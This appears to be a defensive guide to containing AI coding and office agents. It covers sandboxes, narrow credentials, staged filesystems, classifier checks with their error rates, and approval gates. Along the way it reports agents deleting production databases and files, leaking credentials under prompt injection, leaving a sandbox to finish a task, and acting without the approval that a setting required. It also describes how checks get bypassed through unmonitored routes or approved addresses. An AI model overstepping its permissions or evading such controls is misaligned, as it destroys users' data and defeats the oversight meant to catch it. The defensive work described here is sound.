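Yan then simulated a user banning one category of action. The model let through 14% of the tools in the banned category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced the misses only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. When the model classified ten difficult tools ten times each, it gave five of them different action labels in different runs.

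At a 14% miss rate, a company that banned deletion would leave about three out of 20 deletion tools unrestricted. Ordinary tools are probably easier to sort than Yan's, but one mistake may lose a database. A model can still save time by drafting the inventory. A person should then focus on checking the tools it labelled harmless, because the dangerous mistakes will be among them. The model saw only each tool's name, description and inputs, so the reviewer may also need to read the code or try the tool on test data.

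### Permitted steps that add up to a forbidden result

A correct inventory can still miss harm from a combination of actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, but the auditor would receive the full rows, which the user has forbidden.

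To catch this, a check has to trace where the file's contents came from. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files an agent used to make each new one, and treats the new file as possibly containing material from any of them. It detected 86% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 20% without its record of those steps. The test cases were scripted and had complete logs. When part of the record was missing, detection fell to 64%.

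Some combinations of actions are predictable enough to mark in the inventory. The Model Context Protocol post cites a warning by the programmer Simon Willison about agents that can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with outsiders. An attacker who controls one web page or email may be able to make such an agent read the data and send it out. The company can mark which of these three abilities each action uses, and control outside communication more strictly once the agent has used the other two.

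Waghmare and Sufi tested a similar rule on recorded runs. Once an agent had read any data, the rule required approval before the agent could send anything to a destination outside an approved list. It would have required approval for all 29 attack actions they could identify, while a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have caught 18. In the runs without an attack, it would have added only nine approval requests to the simpler rule's 1,895. All 11 extra catches depended on treating a visit to a web page as a way to send data out, so a company that leaves web browsing unrestricted is unlikely to see the same benefit.

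The same problem arises when several agents work together, since one may retrieve the data and another may send it. Their actions should go into a single inventory, even if each agent looks harmless on its own.

### Treat leaks separately

A company can restore a customer list from a copy if an agent deletes it, but can't undo the disclosure if the agent publishes the list and other people download it. *Parallax* (2026) proposes saving enough information before each destructive action to reverse it. It acknowledges that this may not work for sent emails and published messages, and recommends human approval for such irreversible actions.

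Leaks can also be harder to notice, because a copied password keeps working as usual, while a missing file often causes an error that somebody investigates. Among the reports of file damage that stated whether the user knew, 83% of users had noticed the harm immediately. In another 8% of cases the user remained unaware, and these typically involved the theft of credentials.

The company can replace a leaked password, but it can't take back data that someone has already copied with it, and it can't replace customers' addresses or medical records. It therefore needs to prevent leaks by limiting which secrets the agent can read and where it can send data.

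## Contain the agent with a sandbox and limited credentials

The main advantage of a sandbox is that it doesn't depend on speed. Once the environment makes an action impossible, the timing test no longer matters. If an agent can't open the file containing a password, it can't leak the password, whether or not anyone is watching. If the agent's machine at PocketOS had been unable to connect to Railway, or if the token had lacked permission to delete the database, the request would have failed.

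Containment also works when the agent has no reason to suspect an attack. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise in February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt. In 24 of 25 runs, the agent sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The instructions came from the user, so comparing the action with the user's request would have revealed nothing unusual. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network connections could have stopped the transfer.

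### Ways to limit what an agent can reach

Developers mostly use five mechanisms, often in combination.

| Mechanism | What it stops | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system limits | Access to files and networks outside a set policy | Some ordinary tools fail |
| Container | Access to the host machine's files, except shared folders | Setup, and a delay at the start |
| Virtual machine | The same, with a stronger barrier | Memory, startup time and less visibility |
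| Outbound proxy | Connections to unlisted destinations | Somebody has to maintain the list |
| Reviewed working copy | Changes to the originals before approval | Time for review |

With operating-system limits, the agent works on the user's own machine. When a sandboxed program tries to open a file or connect to a server, the operating system checks the attempt against a policy and blocks anything the policy doesn't allow. The policy also covers every program it starts. The limits apply to whatever the script behind `make test` does, so nobody has to predict its behavior.

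A container gives the agent its own set of files but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host. Anthropic runs code for its claude.ai chat service in temporary containers on its own servers. The code can't reach the user's computer, which also means it can't work on files there.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that took full control of it would still face a barrier between it and the host machine. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland explain in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that Cursor rejected virtual machines on macOS because they started too slowly and used too much memory. Small virtual machines reduce the delay. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *DeltaBox* that Firecracker, a common type, takes 120 to 700 milliseconds to restore from a saved state.

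Isolation can also make monitoring harder. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, and customers found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring.

An outbound proxy is a program that all network traffic from the sandbox must pass through, and it forwards only connections to approved destinations. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that file and network limits depend on each other. An agent without network limits could send out any key it can read. If only its network access were limited, it could change files on the machine to gain that access.

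### What two products restrict by default

What a sandbox covers can vary a lot between products. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its coding agent Codex starts with network access off and can usually edit files only in the current workspace. It asks the user before editing files elsewhere or running a command that needs the network.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation. Sandboxed commands can write to the working folder and a temporary folder, and the list of approved network destinations starts empty. However, the commands can still read almost the entire computer, including files that contain credentials, unless the user blocks those files.

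The sandbox also covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file-editing tools and any MCP servers on the machine run outside it. Anthropic therefore recommends running the whole program in a container, virtual machine or similar enclosure for unattended work without permission prompts.

These details could determine whether a sandbox prevents a particular accident. In Claude Code's sandbox, most database software can't connect to a server even if its address is on the approved list, so the tests in the rebuilt Replit case probably couldn't have reached a live database on another server. But on Windows, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user installs a Linux environment. The developer who lost 48,218 files through Windows folder links may not have had this protection available.

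By default, Claude Code also runs commands unsandboxed if a component the sandbox needs is missing. An organisation that relies on the sandbox should change this setting so that the program refuses to start instead.

### Credentials are the other half of the sandbox

File and network limits restrict what the agent can do on its own machine. A credential lets it act on another company's systems, where those limits don't apply. If the sandbox allows connections to a hosting provider, the credential determines what the agent can do there.

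Railway offers four levels of access, which Abdelwahab lists from broadest to narrowest. They would have had different effects at PocketOS.

| Level | What it reaches | Would it have prevented the deletion? |
|---|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the account, across all workspaces | No, the agent had this one |
| Workspace token | One workspace | Only if the database was in another workspace |
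| Project token | One project, or one environment within it | Yes, if it excluded the production environment |
| OAuth permission | What the user has explicitly granted to an outside application | Yes, if the user had not granted the power to delete the database |

A token limited to the staging environment should have been enough for the agent's task. But the token it found was meant for managing web domains, and if those domains belonged to the live site, even a narrower version would have needed access to production. Abdelwahab describes where project tokens work but doesn't mention a limit on what they can do there, so a project token for production might also have been able to delete the database. Crane needed a token that also limited which operations the agent could perform, allowing it to change domains and nothing else.

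A short-lived token expires, often within minutes or hours. Railway issues such tokens through its own MCP server. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces and projects the agent may use, and no token remains on the disk. An agent that later searched old files, as the one at PocketOS did, would find no token to use. But expiry does little to prevent harm while a token is valid, and the deletion at PocketOS took only nine seconds.

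An agent can misuse a tool that this server permits, and it could avoid the server if someone had left a broader token on the machine. Abdelwahab's argument that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is therefore too strong.

Some products keep the real credential away from the agent. In the cloud version of Codex, secrets are available while the environment is being set up, but OpenAI removes them before the agent starts. Claude Code can instead give sandboxed commands a meaningless placeholder, which a proxy replaces with the real credential when a request goes to an approved destination. Cloudflare offers a similar arrangement for agents that run on its network. In one case in Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to a shared computing cluster. If the agent had been given a placeholder, it would have uploaded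 that instead of the token.

A placeholder prevents theft, but the agent can still misuse the credential behind it. If the proxy had attached Crane's token to the deletion request, Railway would have accepted the request as before. A proxy can be stricter if it also examines each request. In the web version of Claude Code, the proxy checks that the agent is sending code to the right branch (a separate line of work in the project) before it adds the GitHub credential. A company can use such checks to limit what an agent can do with a credential that the provider issues only with broad permissions.

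### Filesystems that stage and undo changes

An agent needs to change files to be useful, so the simplest way to protect the originals is to have it work on a copy. OpenAI recommends giving Codex a separate Git branch, saving versions often and reviewing the differences. But Git covers only the files that someone has told it to track, and it keeps their history in an ordinary folder. The agent that deleted 48,218 files also destroyed the project's stored history. Codex and the code editor Zed make the history folder read-only by default. Claude Code's sandbox protects only certain files in the folder, so the agent can save new versions without asking but could also damage the old ones.

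A filesystem can provide wider protection because every change to a file passes through it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents one called YoloFS. When an agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change in a separate staging area and leaves the original unchanged. The agent sees its own changes and can continue working. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. The agent can't apply its changes to the original files, so at the end the user reviews the remaining changes and decides whether to apply them.

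The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, such as when a deployment script copied the source folder and then deleted it. The original files were still safe in all 11 tasks, because the changes still needed the user's approval.

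*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* did not test whether real users would have rejected those three changes. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to spot. In a large project, a deleted folder could be one entry in a list of several thousand.

Staging added little delay. Reading and writing a large file took within 2% of the time it takes on an ordinary filesystem, and applying more than 100,000 changed files at the end of a longer test added 3.5 seconds. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS can require the user's approval before the agent opens a sensitive file, and it blocks access if nobody answers.

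Restoring files alone can leave a running program with outdated information in its memory. Dong and colleagues built a sandbox that restores files and running programs together, in 1.86 milliseconds on average. Two existing sandboxes took 425 and 644 milliseconds in the same test. Saving a snapshot takes about 11 milliseconds and happens while the model produces its next output, so the agent does not have to wait. The method is fast because it stores only what has changed, and a typical step changed about 0.005% of the stored files. Dong and colleagues designed it for agents that try many solutions and return to the best one. It could also make it practical to save a snapshot before every command, but someone would still have to notice that a command did harm.

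Neither system can recall an email or reverse a request to a hosting provider. *Cordon* (2026) extends staging to such actions by holding them in an outbox until the software has checked the whole task. That check could catch harmful combinations of steps, such as the invoice leak that Hossain and colleagues describe. The outbox would be less suitable when the agent needs a reply from the outside service before it can continue.

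Some services have built-in staging. Railway, for example, can collect changes to a project and show them for review before any take effect. The agent at PocketOS used a route that skipped this step, so a company should check whether a provider's staging covers every route its agents can use.

### How far sandboxing reduces permission prompts

If a sandbox limits what a command can do, the agent doesn't need to ask permission for every command. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. In February 2026, Betts and colleagues reported that Cursor's sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than its unsandboxed ones. At that point, about a third of requests on supported systems used the sandbox.

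The two figures aren't directly comparable. Claude Code originally asked before almost every command that could change something, so it had many prompts to remove. Its figure also comes from the developer's own staff. Neither company published the number of sessions or showed that the people and tasks were similar with and without the sandbox. A team that adopts a sandbox should expect fewer prompts but measure the reduction in its own work.

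The YoloFS paper makes a more controlled comparison, giving each product the same 112 simple file tasks. Claude Code needed the user an average of 0.9 times per task on its own and 0.4 times with YoloFS, with similar success rates (98% and 99%). Codex, which has its own sandbox, also averaged 0.4 and completed every task. A program stood in for the user and always allowed the action, permanently if it could. People who refuse some requests, or who grant permission for one action at a time, would probably see more prompts.

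These figures measure convenience. A sandbox that permitted everything would remove every prompt, so interpreting the reduction requires knowing what the sandbox still blocks.

### Exceptions and upkeep

Sandboxes often block harmless work. Of the 290 reports of file misuse described earlier, 41 involved a sandbox that didn't suit the task, because it either blocked legitimate commands or left accessible files unprotected. Some sandboxes stopped a project from building or running its tests. Anthropic warns in its documentation that Docker, a common tool for running containers, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and that some ways of connecting to a Git server fail on macOS.

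When the sandbox blocks something a command needs, the usual remedy is to make an exception, but a broad exception can undo much of the protection. In Claude Code, a command on the exclusion list runs outside the sandbox with all of the user's access. Where possible, it's safer to keep the command in the sandbox and allow only the extra folder or destination it needs.

Claude Code can also ask to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. This helps when the sandbox caused the failure, but frequent requests can lead users to turn the sandbox off. Administrators can disable these retries. Cursor's agents would repeat a blocked command unchanged. Betts and colleagues changed the error messages to name the limit that blocked the command, and the agents then recovered much more easily.

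A sandbox therefore needs continuing maintenance. Anthropic has described sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. OpenAI (2026) gives its own staff sandbox settings that they can't override, adds their usual development folders to the sandbox in advance, and uses logs of blocked connections to find rules that need adjusting. A smaller company could review its sandbox exceptions whenever it updates its inventory of actions.

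### When isolation fails, and when harm stays inside the limits

Isolation is not completely reliable, and Anthropic has seen its models leave a sandbox to finish a task. In the incidents Anthropic describes, the established virtual machines and containers worked and the weaknesses were in components Anthropic had built itself, which is a good reason to use standard isolation software where possible. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* also recommends separate environments for users whose data must not mix, which would limit the damage if one environment failed.

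A more common problem is that a useful agent needs some real access, and a sandbox doesn't slow down any harm the agent does with that access. An agent with permission to change a project folder can empty it in seconds. Cowork lets the user share a folder so that the agent can change files but not delete them. This would prevent accidental deletion, but the agent could still overwrite a file with something useless.

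Data can leave by an approved route in the same way. Cowork has to connect to Anthropic's own service, so that address was on its approved list. An outside report showed that an attacker could use this connection to send a user's files to the attacker's own Anthropic account. The proxy checked the destination address but not which account would receive the data. Anthropic wrote that the sandbox "worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". It has since changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the session's own token.

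Anthropic now regards an approved address as permission to use everything available there. For example, if a company approves a code-hosting site so that its agent can download software, the agent may also be able to publish the company's code there. The company can reduce this risk by approving a narrower address or by using a proxy that allows downloads and refuses uploads. Some access cannot be narrowed this way. An agent that corrects customer records needs permission to change them, and could use that permission to overwrite every record in under a second unless something checks each change before the database accepts it.

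## Check each action automatically before it runs

An inline check examines each tool call before it runs, so it can sometimes tell a correct change to a customer's record from a disastrous one, which neither a sandbox nor a narrower credential can do. Some checks apply fixed rules, which are fast and predictable but cover only what someone has written down. Others use a language model, which can judge cases nobody foresaw but makes mistakes.

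### How a check reaches its verdict

Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, set out the mechanism formally. The check keeps a record of the current state, *s*, which needs to include only the facts that the policy depends on. When the agent proposes a tool call, *t*, the check predicts the next state and applies the policy to it:

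*next state: s′ = Δ(s, t)*

*verdict: Π(s′) = allow or block*

Here Δ describes what each tool does, and Π is the policy.

Suppose a bank's agent tries to change a customer's email address, and the bank requires an identity check before any change. In the current state, the agent has not confirmed who the customer is. The predicted next state, *s′*, contains a new address but no identity check, which violates the policy. The program blocks the call, discards its prediction and returns the reason to the agent, so that the agent can confirm the customer's identity and try again. When the program allows a call, the tool runs and *s′* becomes the current state.

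The call has to wait for the check's result. Otherwise, the record might change before the check can block the call. At PocketOS, even a one-second check could have prevented the deletion if the request had waited for it.

The verdict can be no more accurate than the prediction it is based on. It is easy to predict what a tool that changes one email address will do, but a command such as `make test` doesn't show what the script behind it will do. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that agents often write and run their own scripts, whose effects nobody can model in advance.

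Some newer checks therefore look at system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system, such as to open a file or a network connection. *Tether* (2026) uses these calls to determine whether a command is reading, copying or uploading data. *AgentBouncer* (2026) can block a single system call without stopping the rest of the command. Even so, a check that detects `make test` connecting to the live database might not be able to identify which table the tests are about to recreate.

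### Leaving no way round the check

The idea is much older than AI agents. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, described a "reference monitor", which compares every attempt to use a file, program or device with a list of what the user is authorised to do. The mechanism that does this must be tamper-proof, must run on every attempt, and must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

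Anderson showed how a Honeywell computer could fail these requirements. It restricted each program to its own area of memory, but suspended the restriction whenever the operating system was working on a user's behalf. Treating the operating system as the monitor didn't help, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely.

A check on an agent can have the same gaps. The gateway by Yuan and colleagues covers calls that go through the software they modified, but not calls made directly to an outside service. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor at the tool layer can detect only the actions an agent declares. At PocketOS, for example, a check built into Railway's official tools would not have received the agent's direct request.

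*Kairos* runs its monitor on the host machine and isolates the agent so that everything going in or out must pass through the monitor. A sandbox is therefore useful even for actions it permits, because it can block routes around the check. The check's settings must also be stored where the agent can't edit them.

A few lines of rules can be small enough to test completely, but nobody can test a language model on every conversation it might have to judge. This is a good reason to put the most important prohibitions in fixed rules and apply those before using a model.

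### What fixed rules can guarantee

*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tested the identity rule from the bank example. Its agents handled simulated customer service tasks averaging about nine tool calls each. The researchers counted "writes", meaning calls that change something, and treated a write as unauthorised if it came before a successful identity check.

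Researchers compared three versions of an agent built on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The first had no added controls. The second had software that tracked the phase of the conversation, such as verification or execution, and limited the agent's tools accordingly. The third had a single rule that checked the agent's tool calls. If the agent tried to write data before verifying the customer, the rule intercepted the call and returned a request to verify the customer first.

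| Version | Tasks with an unauthorised write | Tasks completed correctly | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added control | 4.3% | 46.2% | $0.009 |
| Phase tracking | 4.4% | 20.0% | $0.016 |
| Rule at the tool boundary | 0% | 49.0% | $0.022 |

With the rule at the tool boundary, none of the agent's 467 writes ran before verification, which the design almost guarantees. The rule did not measurably reduce task success, since the difference between 46.2% and 49.0% is well within chance. It did more than double the cost of a task, because some conversations became longer.

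Phase tracking failed because the software had to guess the conversation's phase, and when it guessed wrong, it let a write through as legitimate. The rule at the tool boundary checked only whether a successful verification was on record, so the phase didn't matter.

The rule's benefit was small here because this model rarely broke it anyway. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unauthorised writes in 41.7% of the same tasks. Written procedures in its prompt cut this to 15.6%, but lowered its task success from 25.0% to 15.6%. Lim and colleagues did not test the tool-boundary rule on Haiku, where it could have prevented many more unauthorised writes.

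A rule can also help an agent finish its work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used small Python checks on the tool's arguments and the state of the database. The checks raised task success on a benchmark by blocking changes that would have made the task impossible.

Rules also cause false alarms, particularly when they search for suspicious text. Yuan and colleagues' gateway checks calls against 22 patterns for known kinds of attack. In their test, it blocked all 48 attacks, but also 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were database queries whose use of "or" resembled an attack. The researchers chose the 48 attacks from documented techniques and acknowledge that the gateway may miss new techniques.

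### What is hard to write as a rule

A rule can enforce only what someone can express precisely. Many developers give Claude Code security instructions in a plain-language file called CLAUDE.md. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) estimated, using an automated count, that the product's built-in permission rules could enforce 16.6% of these instructions. Comparison with human labels suggested that even this was too high. For example, a permission rule can block a command or a file path, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets" because it doesn't inspect the content being committed.

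More expressive rules can close some of this gap. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) presents a system whose rules can depend on where a request came from and which approvals preceded it. But the system still has to be given the facts its rules depend on. For example, a rule against sending personal data to outsiders needs a detector for personal data, and any such detector is sometimes wrong.

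Solko-Breslin and colleagues show how these uncertainties add up. An agent removes the personal data from file A, combines the result with file B and prepares to send the combined file to a supplier. There is a 90% chance that A contains personal data, a 20% chance that B does, and a 10% chance that the removal fails. If a rule treats every probability below 50% as "no", it concludes that the removal worked and that B is clean, so it allows the transfer. But the risk of a leak could be as high as 30%:

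*highest risk = min(0.9, 0.1) + 0.2 = 0.3*

The minimum applies because personal data from A can leak only if A contains some and the removal fails. The two risks add up fully if they never occur together. If all three events were independent, the risk would be 27.2%, so a company that blocks transfers at 30% would allow this one, but it would block it at the highest possible risk. The company may be unable to check whether the events are independent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use the highest possible risk to be safe, but this estimate can climb towards 100% over a long session, and the check then blocks nearly everything.

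It is even harder to write a rule that determines whether the user authorised an action. For example, "Clean up old branches" might mean the copies on the developer's own machine or the ones on the team's server. A model can at least read the request and compare it with what the agent is about to do.

### Auto mode, step by step

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented check of this kind. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026. By November 12, interactive sessions started in auto mode by default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

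Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a fixed order of decisions. The user's rules come first and can allow an action, block it or require the user's approval. Auto mode suspends rules that are broad enough to let any code run, such as permission to run every Python command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 5% of active command-line users had allowed all shell commands and another 43% had rules almost as broad.

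The next step is a built-in allowlist, which lets most actions that only read data, and most edits to files in the working folder, run without further checks. Exceptions include changes to the agent's own settings. Anthropic reasons that edits to project files don't need to wait for a model to check them, because developers can review them through version control.

Everything else goes to a classifier, a separate language model that judges the action in up to two stages:

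1. A fast filter answers yes or no without any reasoning. Its instructions are to block if in doubt. If it finds no problem, the action runs.
2. If the filter flags the action, the same model considers the same material again, this time reasoning before it answers. Its verdict is final.

This keeps costs down because the slower reasoning is needed only for the minority of actions that the filter flags.

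In one example from Anthropic, a user asks for old branches to be cleaned up, and the agent prepares to delete a batch of branches from the server. The classifier should block this because the request was vague and the deletion would be irreversible. Its instructions list the kinds of action to block, such as destroying data, disabling logs and searching for usable credentials, and some narrow exceptions. Under these instructions, the user has authorised only what they asked for, not everything that might help with the task.

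The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md file and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that they can't persuade the classifier to allow a bad action. It also leaves out the results of tool calls, because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including this material made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

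The classifier therefore lacks some useful facts. If an agent tries to delete a folder whose name came from an earlier command's output, the classifier can't identify the folder, so it now blocks the deletion until the agent writes out the exact path. Claude Code also checks for unsaved work before running a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier.

If the classifier fails to return a verdict, the action doesn't run. After a block, the agent can look for a safer way to continue. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In March, Anthropic said an unattended session would end at that limit. According to the current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working, so a team can't count on repeated blocks to stop an unattended agent.

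Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". The classifier treats this as a reason to block a push, but it has to find the message again at every check. If context compaction removes the message, the limit can be lost. Yue believed her instruction to OpenClaw was lost in a similar way. Anthropic recommends a deny rule when users need a guarantee.

### How often auto mode is wrong

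An automatic check's false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks, and its false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through. In March 2026, Anthropic published both rates from its own tests.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| False negatives, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
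| False negatives, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also clears some actions that the filter rightly flagged. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the history on the server.

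The 17% figure is quite uncertain because it corresponds to about nine misses in 52 cases. The 95% confidence interval (Clopper-Pearson) runs from about 8% to 30%, and even that range assumes that the 52 cases are typical. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they exclude overeager actions that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast filter, so the filter's 6.6% figure may be better than it would be on new cases.

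In August, Anthropic reported a test with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

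Auto mode's earlier 17% miss rate can't be compared directly with the later 7%, because the 17% was measured on the 52 actions by agents trying to help and the 7% on Apollo's deliberately malicious attacks. Anthropic warns against applying the 7% to real use. It has not published a new figure for overeager actions, which resemble most of the recorded accidents more closely than Apollo's attacks do.

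Another August result comes from Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned. It tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and no attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is limited evidence that the classifier works, because attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with permission checks switched off. Automatic review made a clearer difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on that model succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Codex's own automatic review.

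### What the rates mean for 10,000 actions

Percentages can hide how many alarms a team will face, because harmless actions vastly outnumber dangerous ones. The numbers follow from two formulas:

*false blocks = harmless actions × false-positive rate*

*misses = dangerous actions × false-negative rate*

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous. If Anthropic's March rates applied, the results would be roughly as follows.

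| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 848 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions blocked | 18.7 | 16.6 |
| Dangerous actions let through | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Share of blocks that are justified | 2% | 29% |

Even with both stages, most blocks would be false alarms. That is tolerable in auto mode because the agent usually just has to try again. If a person had to investigate each false alarm, 40 might be manageable but 848 probably wouldn't be. Using the fast filter alone would prevent about two more dangerous actions but add about 800 false alarms, or nearly 400 for each dangerous action prevented.

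The number of misses is less certain than it appears in the table. If the two stages together have a false-negative rate between 8% and 30%, they would miss between 1.6 and 6 of the 20 dangerous actions. The assumption that one action in 500 is dangerous is only for illustration.

A company can check some types of action more strictly than others. The number of false blocks depends on how many harmless actions the check examines, so a strict check is practical for rare actions. At the filter's 8.5% false-block rate, an agent that changes the live database once a week would have only four or five harmless changes blocked a year. The frequency column in the inventory shows which actions are rare enough for a strict check.

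### How long the action waits

Fixed rules add very little delay. In Yuan and colleagues' test, 99% of checks finished within about 23 milliseconds. Solko-Breslin and colleagues' probability calculations averaged 221 milliseconds on one set of agent sessions and 303 milliseconds on another, although the researchers excluded the most complex sessions. A person would barely notice either delay in a single action, but 10,000 checks of 303 milliseconds would add about 50 minutes to an agent's work.

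Anthropic doesn't say how long auto mode's classifier takes, only that each check adds a round trip to its servers. The allowlist limits the total delay by letting the agent read and edit project files without going through the classifier. *AgentBouncer* applies its fixed rules first, has a model decide the remaining cases, and saves time by reusing the model's decisions for the rest of the session.

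Reusing an earlier approval carries some risk because the action may no longer be safe. Claude Code reuses permission to connect to a particular server only until new content enters the conversation, then checks again. A company that builds its own check needs a similar expiry rule.

### The dangerous actions that remain

In Anthropic's comparison with 1,053 human testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that this is better than constantly asking people for approval, but objects that 11% still got through. He also doubts that any version could stop certain attacks that arrive through third-party software. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

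Anthropic had already argued in March that the classifier "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable". It compared auto mode with running an agent without any checks, as many developers were doing. It conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. In August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

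The check has prevented some serious accidents. In one long session at Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

Both positions are reasonable, but they suit different kinds of harm. If an agent occasionally overwrites files that the team can restore, blocking five out of six dangerous actions prevents most of the damage. The remaining sixth matters much more if one mistake could destroy the company's only copy of its data. If the check has a 17% chance of missing each such action, and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is about 98%. If the chance of missing each one is 7%, the overall chance is still about 77%.

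A company should therefore not rely on a classifier alone for the few actions it could not recover from. If the agent never needs such an action, the company can block it with a deny rule or give the agent a credential that doesn't permit it. If the agent sometimes needs it, the check must also be able to hold the action until a person decides. *Kairos* observes that a monitor that can only allow or block will block legitimate work if it is strict and let some harm through if it is lenient.

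## Put the confirmation where the agent cannot skip it

A check can avoid that dilemma if it can also hold the action and ask a person. Holding removes the time pressure, because the harm time can't begin until the action does. A deletion that would take one second can wait ten minutes or ten hours, so a slow reviewer delays the company's work without causing any data loss. Khan (2026) states the requirement in *Stop Means Stop*: nothing that needs approval may take effect between the pause and the decision, however long the pause lasts.

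### An instruction to ask is not a gate

A user can write "ask me before you delete anything" in the prompt, or the software can hold every deletion until a person answers. The two look the same as long as the agent follows the instruction. Yue's instruction to OpenClaw was only text in a conversation, so when the agent stopped following it, nothing else protected her inbox.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 production agent systems ask for approval while the agent runs. Many systems also accept rules in plain language. The paper compares this to asking the agent to promise to behave, because the model that might go wrong also interprets the rule. Such a rule may still prevent some bad requests, but the company shouldn't count it as a control in its inventory.

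A setting's name doesn't always show whether confirmation is enforced or left to the agent. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In the Claude chatbot, they set a tool to "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking and said it had inferred permission from their prompt. A draft does little harm, and the product may have changed since, but the same behaviour would matter for a payment. A team can test its own product by telling the agent, in a harmless case, that it needn't ask, and checking that the confirmation request still appears, as it will if the gate is enforced.

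### Cover every route to the action

A gate, like an automatic check, protects only the routes that pass through it, and the agent at PocketOS used a route that lacked the safeguard found in Railway's dashboard. Michael and Roesner found a similar gap in ChatGPT. Its chat mode asked before every action that needed permission, but its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking and offered no permission settings for that browser.

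The best place for a gate is therefore the service that carries out the action, since every route ends there. If the service has no gate, the company can build one and block the other routes. Khan did this by setting the operating system to block every network connection except the one to the gate. With this setup, if a developer forgets to connect a tool to the gate, the tool fails with an error instead of acting without approval.

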